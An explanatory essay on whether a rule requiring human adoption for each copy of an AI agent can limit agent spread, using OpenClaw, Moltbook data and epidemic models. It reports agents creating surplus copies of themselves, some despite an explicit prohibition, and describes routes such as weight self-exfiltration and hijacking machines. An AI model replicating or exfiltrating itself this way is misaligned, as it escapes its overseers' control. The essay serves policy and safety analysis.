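# Can requiring human adoption for every copy limit how far AI agents spread?

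## What it means for an AI agent to spread, and what an adoption requirement is

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps. It can read and answer email, run programs, browse the web, and keep working on a task while the person who assigned it is away. Like other software, an agent can run in many places at once. Starting another copy requires the agent's files and a computer to run them on. Agents can handle files and operate computers, so an agent can sometimes start a copy without a person's help. An agent spreads when the number of its running copies grows.

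Some people want this growth to happen only through human choices. They propose an adoption requirement, which is a rule or technical check that stops a copy of an agent from running until a person has adopted it. A person adopts a copy by buying it, agreeing to it or opening an account for it. Supporters fear losing control, because agents that multiply without human involvement could become more numerous than anyone intended and run on machines that nobody responsible can reach.

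### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program from early 2026, is a convenient example because much of it is plain text. People install an OpenClaw agent on a computer and talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp, Discord and Telegram, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents. Unlike a chatbot in a browser tab, the agent has its own folder of files and keeps running between conversations.

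The model does the reasoning. It is a file of trained numbers, called weights, which only turn one stretch of text into another. OpenClaw works with models from different makers. Some of the Bau Lab agents use Claude. Its maker, Anthropic, does not release the weights, so these agents have to send each request over the internet to a server that runs Claude. Other agents use Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run.

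The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a running loop. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical loop. The scaffold passes the model a goal and the latest observations. The model writes a plan and a next action, the scaffold carries out that action as a command on the computer, and the output becomes the next observation. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished. OpenClaw adds a "heartbeat", which prompts the agent about every half hour to check email or do maintenance, even if nobody has written to it.

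Agents differ from one another mostly in their identity files, a handful of short text files. According to *Agent workspace*, a page of OpenClaw's manual, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and AGENTS.md holds its operating instructions. OpenClaw loads both at the start of every session. MEMORY.md holds the agent's notes for later, and the agent can edit any of these files. Two of the Bau Lab agents, Ash and Quinn, have the same model weights (Kimi K2.5) but different files and tools. Ash manages a chat server for experiments on how agents interact, while Quinn collects and summarises AI news.

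Identity files are easy to copy. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* advises owners to back up the folder that holds them in a private repository. Login credentials and session transcripts are stored elsewhere on the machine, so someone who restores only the backup gets the agent's character and memory but not access to its accounts.

All of this needs computing power. The Bau Lab agents run on rented virtual machines, each of which is a share of a computer in a data centre, and a single command starts each agent. A modest machine is enough for the scaffold and the identity files if the model runs elsewhere. Running the weights takes more computing power. Pan and colleagues worked with models of 14 billion trained numbers, which fit on a personal computer, and with others of more than 100 billion, which need far more powerful hardware.

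A "copy" can be another running agent with the same weights, or one with the same identity files, possibly on different weights. Pan and colleagues use a stricter test for self-replication. The system must, by its own actions, create a running copy with the same functions on a device it can reach, and the copy must keep running if the original stops. Under this test, a duplicate file on a disk doesn't count as a copy, nor does a second agent that depends on the first.

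### What adoption asks of a person

Of the three forms of adoption, purchase is the one that requires money and a means of payment. The price gives the buyer some reason to consider whether the agent is worth having, and the payment usually leaves a record with a bank or card company. The buyer has that reason to hesitate with every copy if the seller charges per copy, but only once if the seller charges a flat fee.

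Consent means that someone learns a copy is about to start and agrees to it. This costs nothing and leaves no record unless someone keeps one. Consent also varies in quality more than the other forms of adoption, because the person may have read what the agent will do or may have just clicked a button to get past a prompt.

To open an account, a person gives details, commonly an email address or phone number, and accepts the provider's terms. The account is mainly useful to the provider, which can count, bill or suspend it. The person need not have any particular copy of an agent in mind when opening the account, and may later start many copies under the same login.

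OpenClaw involves some of these acts more than others. The program is free, so nobody has to buy it. Installing it amounts to consent, at least for the first agent. Any accounts are with the services around it, such as the messaging app, the company that runs the model, or the firm that rents out the machine. OpenClaw's setup guide also lists a file, USER.md, for a profile of the user, which shows that the designers expected a person to be there but doesn't prove that one is. An account may not prove it either, since Bau Lab reports that a new agent typically has an email account and a social media presence within a week.

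Flux, one of Bau Lab's own agents, is a hard case for any definition of adoption. It started through a conversation with Ash, an agent that people in the lab had adopted, and the lab describes it as the product of "bot-to-bot interaction rather than human setup". People in the lab know about Flux and list it on their website, but the lab's account doesn't make clear whether anyone agreed to it before it started. If permission for Ash covers whatever Ash starts, Flux is an adopted copy. If every copy needs its own agreement from a person, and nobody gave it beforehand, Flux is an unadopted copy. An adoption requirement has to state which reading applies, because under the first, one person's decision would cover an unlimited line of descendants.

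Other routes involve no adopter at any point. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its weights off the systems of whoever controls it. In a takeover of machines, an agent breaks into other people's computers and runs there. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype that runs its AI model on the computers it infects. In autonomous resource acquisition, an agent obtains money, accounts or computing power without a person providing them.

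The routes can combine. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) consider agents that put their own software on the internet, acquire resources and keep improving themselves, perhaps for months or years before they become dangerous. An adoption requirement would forbid every such copy. But a rule enforced through buyers, sellers and account holders can't be enforced that way when a copy starts without any of them. Stopping those copies would depend on technical checks and on the security of the machines and the model weights.

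### Where the idea comes from

The best-known source is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March that year. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together scientists from China and the West. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. The statement proposes several limits that AI systems should never cross. The first rules out any system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This applies to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability.

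The Beijing line restricts what a system is *able* to do, while an adoption requirement restricts what may start running and leaves the ability alone. That makes the Beijing line hard to keep, because 11 of the 32 systems that Pan and colleagues tested could already copy themselves without help once asked to. The line also requires a person to assist with the copying as well as approve it, whereas an adopter might only pay.

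The Beijing line is looser in another respect, because it does not specify who must approve or whether one approval can cover many copies. An engineer who approves a million copies in an afternoon and helps start them has arguably satisfied it. An adoption requirement that applied to each copy would demand a million adoptions, though not necessarily by a million different people. Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations close to the Dialogues, discussed the half of the line on self-improvement and conceded that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". The half on copying has the same gap, and requiring adoption is one way to fill it, since purchase, consent and account creation are at least events that somebody can check.

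Later restatements mostly kept the idea and shortened the wording. The Beijing signatories had already placed the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice in 2024, added that developers should demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as those from Beijing. The World Economic Forum (2025) listed "unauthorized self-replication" among its examples of behaviour to rule out, a phrase that leaves open whose authorisation counts. Evolutionary biologists, reasoning from natural selection, have called for complete human control of AI reproduction.

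The widest appeal came in September 2025, when two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The call itself does not mention copying, but the questions and answers published with the French version, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, give as one example a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". This wording drops the requirement of human assistance, and the organisers say the campaign endorses no specific red line. More than 300 prominent figures have backed the call, but their support for having red lines is weak evidence that they support this one.

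The US Congress has only touched on the idea. The *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a House bill described by Rep. Sherman's office, would set up a federal research programme on ways to monitor AI systems for traits including self-replication and to prevent those traits. It would not regulate who may start a copy.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further and takes a different approach. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported at its release in September 2026 that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity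 to automate AI research. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, names the subversion of shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks as capabilities that a new federal agency would ensure are removed, and does not mention copying. A person's consent would not make a banned system lawful. For advanced systems short of the ban, Cappelletti describes federal approval before deployment, which differs from adoption because an agency would decide about a system, rather than a person deciding about a copy.

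### Speed, ceiling and withdrawal

People may have different goals in limiting the spread of agents, and a requirement that meets one goal can fail to meet the others.

Speed is how fast copies multiply. It depends partly on the reproduction number, which is the average number of further copies that one copy leads to over its lifetime. Spread grows when this number exceeds one. Speed depends just as much on how long each round of copying takes. Starting from one copy, if every copy leads to two more, the newest generation has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, members after ten rounds. This takes ten days if each round takes a day, but twenty weeks if each round has to wait two weeks for someone to decide.

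The ceiling is the largest number of copies that a route of spread can sustain. For adopted copies, it is roughly the number of willing adopters multiplied by the copies per adopter, meaning the number of running copies that one person's adoption permits or leads to. Ten million adopters make ten million copies at one copy each and a billion at a hundred each, and both cases formally satisfy the rule that every copy needs an adopter. For agents that take over machines, the ceiling depends instead on how many vulnerable machines are powerful enough to run them. A delay before each adoption slows growth towards the ceiling but doesn't necessarily lower it.

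Withdrawal is the ability to stop copies that are already running, and it depends on who controls the model and the hardware. Pan and colleagues point out that an agent relying on a model at a remote server stops, along with all its replicas, when the company shuts that server down. This is true whether or not anyone adopted the replicas. If an agent's open weights sit on its owner's computer, the model's developer cannot shut it down, even if the owner has paid for the hardware, agreed to everything and registered an account. A register of adopters would help the authorities find such copies and ask for their removal, but would not itself let them stop the copies. The organisers of the Global Call also treat withdrawal separately, listing alongside their example on self-replication a "termination principle", which would ban developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down once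 they have lost meaningful control.

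## What counts as a copy, and how many copies one adoption permits

Applying a rule that every copy needs an adopter requires deciding what counts as a copy. For example, a person might run two OpenClaw agents on her own computer, both started from the same identity files and both sending their requests to Claude over the internet. Suppose she has had three conversations with each agent, and each agent has started ten sub-agents, which are helpers that each handle part of a task in a separate conversation. Depending on the unit, she has zero, one, two, 22 or 26 copies.

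### Five possible units

She has no copies if a copy is a set of weights on a disk, because Claude's weights stay on servers she doesn't control. Requiring adoption for each set of weights would cover self-exfiltration and downloads of open-weight models, but it would miss almost all growth among agents that use a hosted model. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent built on a closed model replicates by copying only its software and configuration, while one built on an open model has to copy the weights too. Even with an open model, one set of weights can serve many agents at once, so a single adoption would permit as many agents as the hardware can run.

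Counting distinct sets of identity files gives one copy, since her two agents began with the same text. But that text can change. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, left OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Some rewrote their own SOUL.md files in response to what they read there, while agents built on weaker models did not. Two agents with identical files can therefore come to count as different copies, even though no new agent has started. Separate agents can also have identical files. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that someone can install the same files twice, or restore them after the owner has withdrawn permission. They propose giving each new agent its own number and a record of its parent, whatever its files contain.

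Counting running agents gives two. This unit best fits the purpose of an adoption requirement, because agents use computing power and act in the world when they are running. But a rule that counted every start would require a new adoption after each restart or upgrade. Zhu and Wang avoid this by distinguishing replacement, where a new version starts as the old one stops, from a fork, where one agent becomes two or more. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction, in which an agent keeps its identifier through a restart but a forked copy gets a new one.

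Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) open *How to Count AIs* with a story in which a user taps "Yes" to a suggestion about slow internet, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself. They ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen. Counting the sub-agents raises the figure to 22. They also cite the makers of Kimi K2.5, who say the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. Many sub-agents disappear when they finish their work, so requiring an adoption for each would mean a great many approvals for agents that exist only briefly. Exempting them would leave a large gap, because an agent could do through sub-agents whatever it was not allowed to do through copies.

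The count of 26 comes from treating each conversation as a copy. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, in which an instance is a context window (the text that a model is working from) together with the user who began it. Asking a chatbot to regenerate a reply creates a new instance, because the two versions can continue separately. That level of detail helps an investigator find which conversation went wrong, but it makes little sense for adoption, since a person would need to adopt a copy to get a second answer.

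The running agent seems the best unit to count when limiting spread, as long as sub-agents count towards their parent's total. This requires a reliable way to link each sub-agent to its parent. Chan and colleagues propose that each instance's ID list the IDs of its ancestors and descendants. They concede that the company running the model can't detect every new instance, for example when a user combines several into their own system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that ordinary access tokens don't provide the link either.

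Arbel and colleagues give a reason to care less about the number of copies. Their "thin" identity only ties each AI action to a responsible human, so it works the same way whether that human has one agent or eighteen. People are also harder to multiply than agents, because stealing a human identity is far harder than starting another instance. But identifying the person responsible for each agent does not limit how many agents that person has.

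### Moltbook's 88 agents per person

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. The security firm Wiz found the site's database exposed and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site had about 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how many agents one person could register, and it had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI.

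If opening an account counts as adoption, each adopter on Moltbook accounted for 88 copies on average. A few owners could have had thousands of agents each while most had one. The figure also counts registrations, which can exist in a database without any software running.

Counting only active agents gives a much lower figure. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026) collected posts and comments from the site's first eight months and found that about 185,000 agents had written anything, about 12% of the 1.5 million. The number active in a single week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. Even if the 17,000 owners had controlled every agent active in the peak week, they would have averaged about seven each.

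These figures don't count running agents either. An agent may read the site without posting, or work for its owner elsewhere. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that agents on Moltbook typically woke every four hours or more and were otherwise dormant. A count at any one moment would therefore miss most of them.

Some of the apparent agents may have been people. Li examined 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, assuming that an agent posts at regular intervals when left alone and irregularly when a human prompts it. About 15% posted regularly enough to look autonomous, 55% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Timing is indirect evidence, since an unreliable server can also make an agent post irregularly. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a separate study of the site, concluded that outsiders cannot tell whether a given agent is autonomous, directed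 by a human or operated by one.

Registrations kept rising anyway. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's homepage later showed more than 2.8 million agents and that linking an agent to a human operator was optional. So a complete list of accounts would not have shown an adopter for every agent.

### Alice's copies

The essay *Personality Self-Replicators*, which is mainly about agents that spread beyond anyone's control, includes a deliberately harmless example. Alice creates an OpenClaw agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself onto a rented DigitalOcean server. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her login to rent the server, installs OpenClaw, copies over its identity files and starts the new agent. The files total only about 50 kilobytes, and BobClaw doesn't need to copy any model weights because both agents use a model hosted elsewhere.

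Alice has adopted the new agent by any reasonable standard. She asked for it, the server is in her account, and she pays the bill. Her being asleep makes no difference, because she agreed to this particular copy beforehand.

Suppose instead that Alice had only told BobClaw to make sure someone always answers her messages, and it decided to create a second agent to help. The account and the bill are still hers, so a rule based on purchase or account creation would treat the new agent as adopted. A rule based on consent might not, because Alice never agreed to a copy.

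Alice's attention matters more after the copy has started. If she forgets about the server and her card keeps paying for it, the agent may run unsupervised for months. The essay lists a human who "isn't paying attention" among its more concerning cases. An adoption requirement that applies only at the start would not address this. Making adoptions expire would at least remind her of the agent.

The agent on the rented server might then start a third agent. Alice asked for only one copy, but the agent on the server has BobClaw's files. If those files include notes of her instruction, that agent could treat the instruction as its own and carry it out again, and so could every agent after it. If each agent makes one copy per round and every copy inherits permission to do the same, the population doubles each round. After twenty rounds, Alice's single request would cover more than a million agents.

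Zhu and Wang illustrate the same problem with money. Suppose an agent with permission to spend 100 units is replaced by two successors, and each receives the original permission. Together they can spend 200, although each stays within its limit. Zhu and Wang propose that a fork should divide the parent's remaining permission instead of duplicating it, with a ceiling on the whole population. In Alice's case, permission for five agents would remain permission for five, whichever of them did the copying. Withdrawing permission from an agent would also withdraw it from all its descendants. Zhu and Wang prove that the scheme has these properties if every controlled action passes through a checkpoint outside the agents' reach, so an agent that bypassed the checkpoint would not be bound by the limit.

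### Agents that make more copies than they need

Researchers have tested what agents do in BobClaw's position when given only a general instruction. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the predecessor of Liu and colleagues' report, introduced an experiment in which an agent had to keep an online service healthy, and its instructions did not mention copying. Zhang and colleagues extended the experiment to two scenarios, running each of 21 model variants ten times per scenario. The agent ran as a service on Kubernetes, a system for managing many copies of a program across a cluster of machines, and could add copies of itself with ordinary commands.

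In the first scenario, a surge in demand slowed the service down, and the agent had to restore normal response times. Three copies were enough to do this. In the second, an automatic process kept removing the agent's copies to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent set up a separate deployment (a group of copies that Kubernetes manages together) that the process was not shrinking. In both scenarios, they recorded how often an agent created more copies than the task required. The table shows this overuse rate for eight of the models.

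| Model | Surge in demand | Copies being removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Across all 21 variants, agents made surplus copies in 71 of 210 trials during the surge and in 67 of 210 when something was removing copies. Although the totals are similar, mostly different models were responsible in each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 restored the service in every surge trial without making surplus copies, but made them in nine of ten trials in the other scenario. Its surge results alone would have misled anyone deciding whether to approve it.

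Many of the surplus copies look like mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working replacement, saw that the original was still shrinking, and wrongly concluded that it needed another. In the second scenario, the agents were told to keep the service available while the operator's own process was taking it down, so creating copies was arguably obedience. But whether an agent creates surplus copies through confusion or a wish to survive makes little difference to how many there are.

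Zhang and colleagues also repeated the surge with four models, adding a line that forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources, which left them no permitted way to add copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, and o4-mini copied in two trials, down from nine. Qwen3-32B still copied in nine of ten trials. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied in all ten, though never more than it needed. When the researchers also warned that failure would mean shutdown, o4-mini copied in three trials instead of two, which is too small a change to show anything.

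Each model had only ten trials, so the individual rates are rough. Liu and colleagues' report, by an overlapping team, repeats these termination results, so it doesn't confirm the finding independently. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the experiments show that giving an agent permission to run a service can lead to copies nobody asked for, even when the agent never leaves its operator's machines.

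### One approval per adopter or one per copy

An adoption rule could require one approval per adopter. Under this reading, Flux, the Bau Lab agent that came out of a conversation with another agent, counts as adopted. The rule would place almost no burden on Alice, but it would have allowed all the surplus copies in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Requiring one approval per copy would limit the number of copies, because Alice can only approve so many. It would also inconvenience people who are doing nothing wrong. If each approval took ten seconds, a task with 100 sub-agents would need almost 17 minutes of approvals. A service that needed more copies to handle an overnight surge would stay slow until its owner woke up. Chan and colleagues, writing about identifiers rather than approvals, doubt that universal requirements are warranted and suggest focusing on settings such as large payments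 and contact with people. They also note that anyone who runs an agent without a provider would need an easy way to get an ID, or risk being excluded from services that require one.

As a compromise, a user could approve a total number of agents. Alice could allow five, and every copy and sub-agent would count toward that total, as in Zhu and Wang's scheme. A limit of three would have prevented the surplus copies in the surge without anyone having to approve each copy. The limit would have to cover everything the agent starts, since in the other scenario the agents could add copies by creating a new deployment. The user would still choose the number, and if she can enter 10,000 as easily as five, the number of adopters will be a poor guide to how many agents are running.

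## How a human decision changes the speed and the ceiling of spread

The number of copies per adopter also affects whether an agent spreads at all. Researchers have long studied how infections and product recommendations pass from person to person, and much of their mathematics applies to adopted copies.

For adopted copies, the reproduction number, R, is a product of three quantities:

R = people reached per copy × share who accept × copies per adopter

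A copy reaches someone when the agent or its owner offers that person a copy, and the formula counts everyone reached over the copy's lifetime. Marketing researchers use nearly the same formula for referral campaigns. *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks* (2007) multiplies the share of recipients who pass a message on by the average number of referrals they send. The formula for agents also multiplies by the number of copies per adopter.

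*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) found few quantitative models of how AI technologies spread, so the numbers for agents in the examples below are invented.

### The threshold at one

Suppose each copy reaches 20 people, 3% of them accept, and each adopter starts one copy. Each copy then leads to an average of 20 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.6 new copies, so R is 0.6. A thousand first copies lead to 600 more, then 360, then 216, and the total approaches 2,500. *Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts and Peretti, 2007) gives the general rule that N first cases grow to a total of about N ÷ (1 − R) when R is below one. *Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (2011) found that a formula of this kind accurately predicted the average size of real referral chains.

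If each adopter starts two copies instead, R doubles to 1.2 and the rounds grow from 1,000 copies to 1,200 to 1,440. After 20 rounds, the newest round alone has about 38,000 copies. Yet 97% of offers still fail, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a requirement is working. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) makes the same point about agents that ask permission to start other agents: the approval rate times the number of attempts sets the threshold, and above it only a cap on total starts limits the population.

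The threshold applies to averages, so chance matters while there are few copies. If the 20 people decide independently, more than half of all copies get no adopter. Even when R is 1.2, a line that starts from a single copy has about an 82% chance of dying out. With a thousand starting copies, the chance that every line dies out is practically zero.

### What a delay does

The speed of spread depends on the length of a round as well as on R, because R doesn't measure time. If all of a copy's successors start together at the end of a round, the newest generation doubles in size every ln 2 ÷ ln R rounds. When R is 1.2, doubling takes 3.8 rounds, or about 53 days if each round lasts two weeks.

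Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, reach a similar result with a growth model for populations of agents. They calculate the growth rate by taking the number of new copies each copy gains per attempt, subtracting the fraction of copies lost during the attempt, and dividing the result by the time an attempt takes. If gains and losses per attempt stay the same, doubling that time halves the growth rate but cannot turn growth into decline.

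A delay can stop growth as well as slow it if copies have limited lifetimes. Suppose a copy runs for 40 days and approaches people one at a time. If each person takes two days to answer, the copy reaches 20 people. If a waiting period stretches this to four days, it reaches only ten, and with two copies per adopter, R falls from 1.2 to 0.6. The waiting period stops growth here only because copies expire and make their offers one after another. If a copy could approach all 20 people on its first day, the waiting period would slow the spread but leave R at 1.2.

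### A second route without adopters

So far, every new copy has had an adopter. With one copy per adopter, R is 0.6. If each copy also leads to an average of 0.5 copies that nobody adopted, the total is 1.1 and spread grows, although neither route could sustain itself alone. If unadopted copies add only 0.3, the total is 0.9 and spread dies out, with a thousand first copies leading to a total of about 10,000.

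Together, the two routes produce 10,000 copies, far more than the 2,500 from adoption alone or the roughly 1,400 from the second route alone. This is because unadopted copies also make offers to people, and adopted copies also produce unadopted ones. Of the 9,000 copies after the first thousand, 6,000 have adopters, compared with 1,500 if adoption were the only route. A regulator who counted only adopted copies would see their number quadruple and might blame the adoption rules, even though the second route caused the increase.

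In this example, an adoption requirement keeps the total below one as long as the second route adds less than 0.4. Reducing acceptance from 3% to 1% would lower adoption's share to 0.2, so the second route could add almost 0.8. But if unadopted copies each lead to more than one further unadopted copy, no adoption rule can stop the growth, even if everyone refuses every offer. The ceiling then depends on the resources the second route uses up, such as machines or stolen accounts.

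Adding the two numbers is correct only if adopted and unadopted copies behave alike. When they don't, epidemiologists use a next-generation matrix, which *Mathematical epidemiology* describes as a table of how many new cases of each type one case of each type causes. R is then the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the population multiplies per round once the mix of types has settled. For example, suppose people can recognise unadopted copies and refuse all their offers:

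| New copies | From each adopted copy | From each unadopted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 0.6 | 0 |
| Unadopted | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second route is as strong as in the growing case above, but R is now 0.6 instead of 1.1. Starting from 1,000 adopted copies, the spread ends at 2,500 adopted and 2,500 unadopted copies. A requirement that lets people check whether the agent making an offer has its own adopter could therefore limit spread more than one that only checks whether the new person agrees.

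Routes that feed each other have the opposite effect. *Dynamic shift in the dominant transmission route of clade Ib monkeypox virus* (Miura, Leung and colleagues, 2026) models mpox outbreaks in which the virus spreads through both sexual and nonsexual contact. Its table gives four reproduction numbers, one for each combination of how a person caught the virus and how they pass it on. In one scenario, all four were below one, the highest being 0.97, but the overall R was 1.31 and the outbreak grew. Similarly, if each route by which agents spread is tested separately, every route could pass even though the agents spread through the routes combined.

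### Where growth stops

When R is above one, growth continues until copies run short of new people. If each person adopts at most once, the standard final-size equation gives the share z of the population that has adopted by the end:

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

*Stochastic epidemic models* (2009) explains that a person stays uninfected only by escaping the pressure from everyone who was ever infected. Similarly, a non-adopter has to refuse every offer they receive. With R at 1.2, z, the share of people who ever adopt, is about 31%. In a population of 10 million, that means 3.1 million adopters and, at two copies each, 6.3 million copies. Since each copy makes 20 offers, the average person receives 12 or 13. If people accept 3% of offers, the chance of refusing that many is just over two-thirds, which matches the share who never adopt.

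Spread slows well before it ends. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme, 2025) shows that each case leads to fewer than one new case, on average, once the share of people who can still catch the disease drops below 1/R. Here that happens when about 17% of people have adopted a copy. The many copies already running still make offers, which raises adoption to 31%.

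The table shows the equation's results for different numbers of copies per adopter. The other values stay fixed at 20 people reached, 3% acceptance, a population of 10 million and 1,000 initial copies.

| Copies per adopter | R | Share who adopt | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | almost none | 2,500 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 31% | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 1.8 | 73% | 22 million |
| 4 | 2.4 | 88% | 35 million |

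Going from one copy per adopter to two multiplies the final number by about 2,500 because it moves R above the threshold. *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) notes that a disease outbreak below the threshold ends at a size of the same order as the number of initial cases. Similarly, a thousand first copies would lead to a final number of 2,500 whether the country had 10 million people or a billion. Above the threshold, the final number depends on the population and hardly at all on the number of first copies.

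Going from two copies per adopter to four multiplies the final number of copies by more than five. The maximum, if everyone adopted, only doubles from 20 million to 40 million, but the extra copies also make offers, which brings the actual total much closer to that maximum. A limit on copies per adopter therefore reduces the total more than proportionally.

These figures depend on what 3% acceptance means. In the table, anyone might accept an offer eventually, with a 3% chance each time. If instead 3% of people would accept immediately and the other 97% never would, R would still be 1.2 with two copies per adopter, but only 300,000 people could ever adopt. About 94,000 of them would, running 188,000 copies instead of 6.3 million. *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) treats people who are immune from the start in the same way. Early growth looks identical in both cases,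 so a regulator watching the first few rounds could not tell which ceiling applied.

### Adoption through advertising and news

The final-size equation assumes that, after the first thousand, people hear about the agent only from existing copies and their owners. In practice, people also learn about products from advertisements and the news. Frank Bass combined both influences in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested the model against data on eleven consumer durables. The Bass model is:

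dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and 1 − F is the share who have not. The coefficient p measures the strength of broadcast influence, which works even when nobody has adopted. The coefficient q measures the strength of imitation, whose effect grows with F. In *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate the number of adopters so far by multiplying F by the market potential m, the number of people who will ultimately adopt.

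This model has no threshold. *Bass-SIR model for diffusion of new products* (Fibich, 2016) shows that while outside influence continues, everyone in the market potential eventually adopts, even if adopters stop influencing others after a while. An R below one is therefore weak protection against an agent that a company keeps advertising. In the first example, R was 0.6 and a thousand first copies led to a total of 2,500. If advertising brought in a thousand new first copies every week, the total after a year would be about 130,000. Growth would be steady rather than exponential, and would continue until no willing people were left.

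Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.4 per month. Half of the eventual adopters then adopt within about 7 months, and 90% within 12 or 13. If an adoption requirement halves q, perhaps because people can no longer set up an agent for a friend in one step, these times rise to 11 and 21 months. With no imitation (q = 0), reaching half takes almost three years. The number of eventual adopters is the same in every case.

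Lowering the ceiling would require a smaller m or fewer copies per adopter. An adoption requirement could reduce m by imposing a price or an identity check that some people would never accept.

People also stop using products. Langrené and colleagues describe an extension in which adopters leave at a steady rate and may adopt again later. If 10% left each month in the example above, the number of current adopters would settle at about 77% of m. That would lower the number of running copies only if agents stop running when their owners lose interest.

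### When reach and acceptance vary

The final-size equation assumes uniform mixing, in which everyone is equally likely to receive the next offer, but real contacts are uneven. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated an attack spreading among AI agents and found that, among those infected by time step 30, 43% infected no other agent, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of later infections. If adopted copies spread this unevenly, limiting the few that spread most could reduce R more than adding a small inconvenience for everyone.

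Contacts also cluster. People tend to recommend things to the same friends and colleagues, so many offers go to people who already have the product. In Fibich's simulations, products spread more slowly when people influenced only their nearest neighbours than when everyone could influence everyone. A forecast that assumes uniform mixing therefore tends to be too high.

Knowing R may not be enough to determine the ceiling. Miura and colleagues kept R at 1.31 and varied how much of the spread came from each kind of contact. The final share infected ranged from 9.1% to 62%, while the uniform-mixing equation gives 43% for the same R. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which applies epidemic models to unsafe behaviour among agents, concludes that R has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be taken from a benchmark. The same caution seems right for adoption, since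 an agent sold to companies would reach different people from one that friends recommend to each other.

Acceptance can change too. The first people to hear about an agent may be enthusiasts, and acceptance would then fall as offers reach everyone else. Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), in a longer version of the marketing article, say that treating people as behaving the same at every step is a simplifying assumption, because someone who clicks on an advertisement may forward it more or less often than someone who receives it from a friend. Acceptance may also rise as more people see others using the agent, or as agents learn to persuade or deceive them. With 20 people reached per copy and one copy per adopter, R rises above one when acceptance passes 5%.

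The second route can also become more effective as the number of agents grows. Crawley and Tanaka model agents that work together to gain computing resources and start more agents, with larger groups succeeding more often. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds in 10% of attempts but needs 20% to replace its losses, so it shrinks. Each doubling of the group removes a small fixed fraction of the remaining failures, and the success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents. Above that size, the group grows even though no individual agent has become more capable. Crawley and Tanaka chose these numbers as an illustration and do not establish whether any current population is near such a threshold.

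This matters in the case where adoption contributed 0.6 and the second route 0.3. A developer who measured the 0.3 with a few dozen copies might conclude that spread would die out at about 10,000 copies. But if copies working together raised the second route's contribution above 0.4 before that point, spread would grow instead, even with the adoption requirement fully in force and each adopter still limited to one copy.

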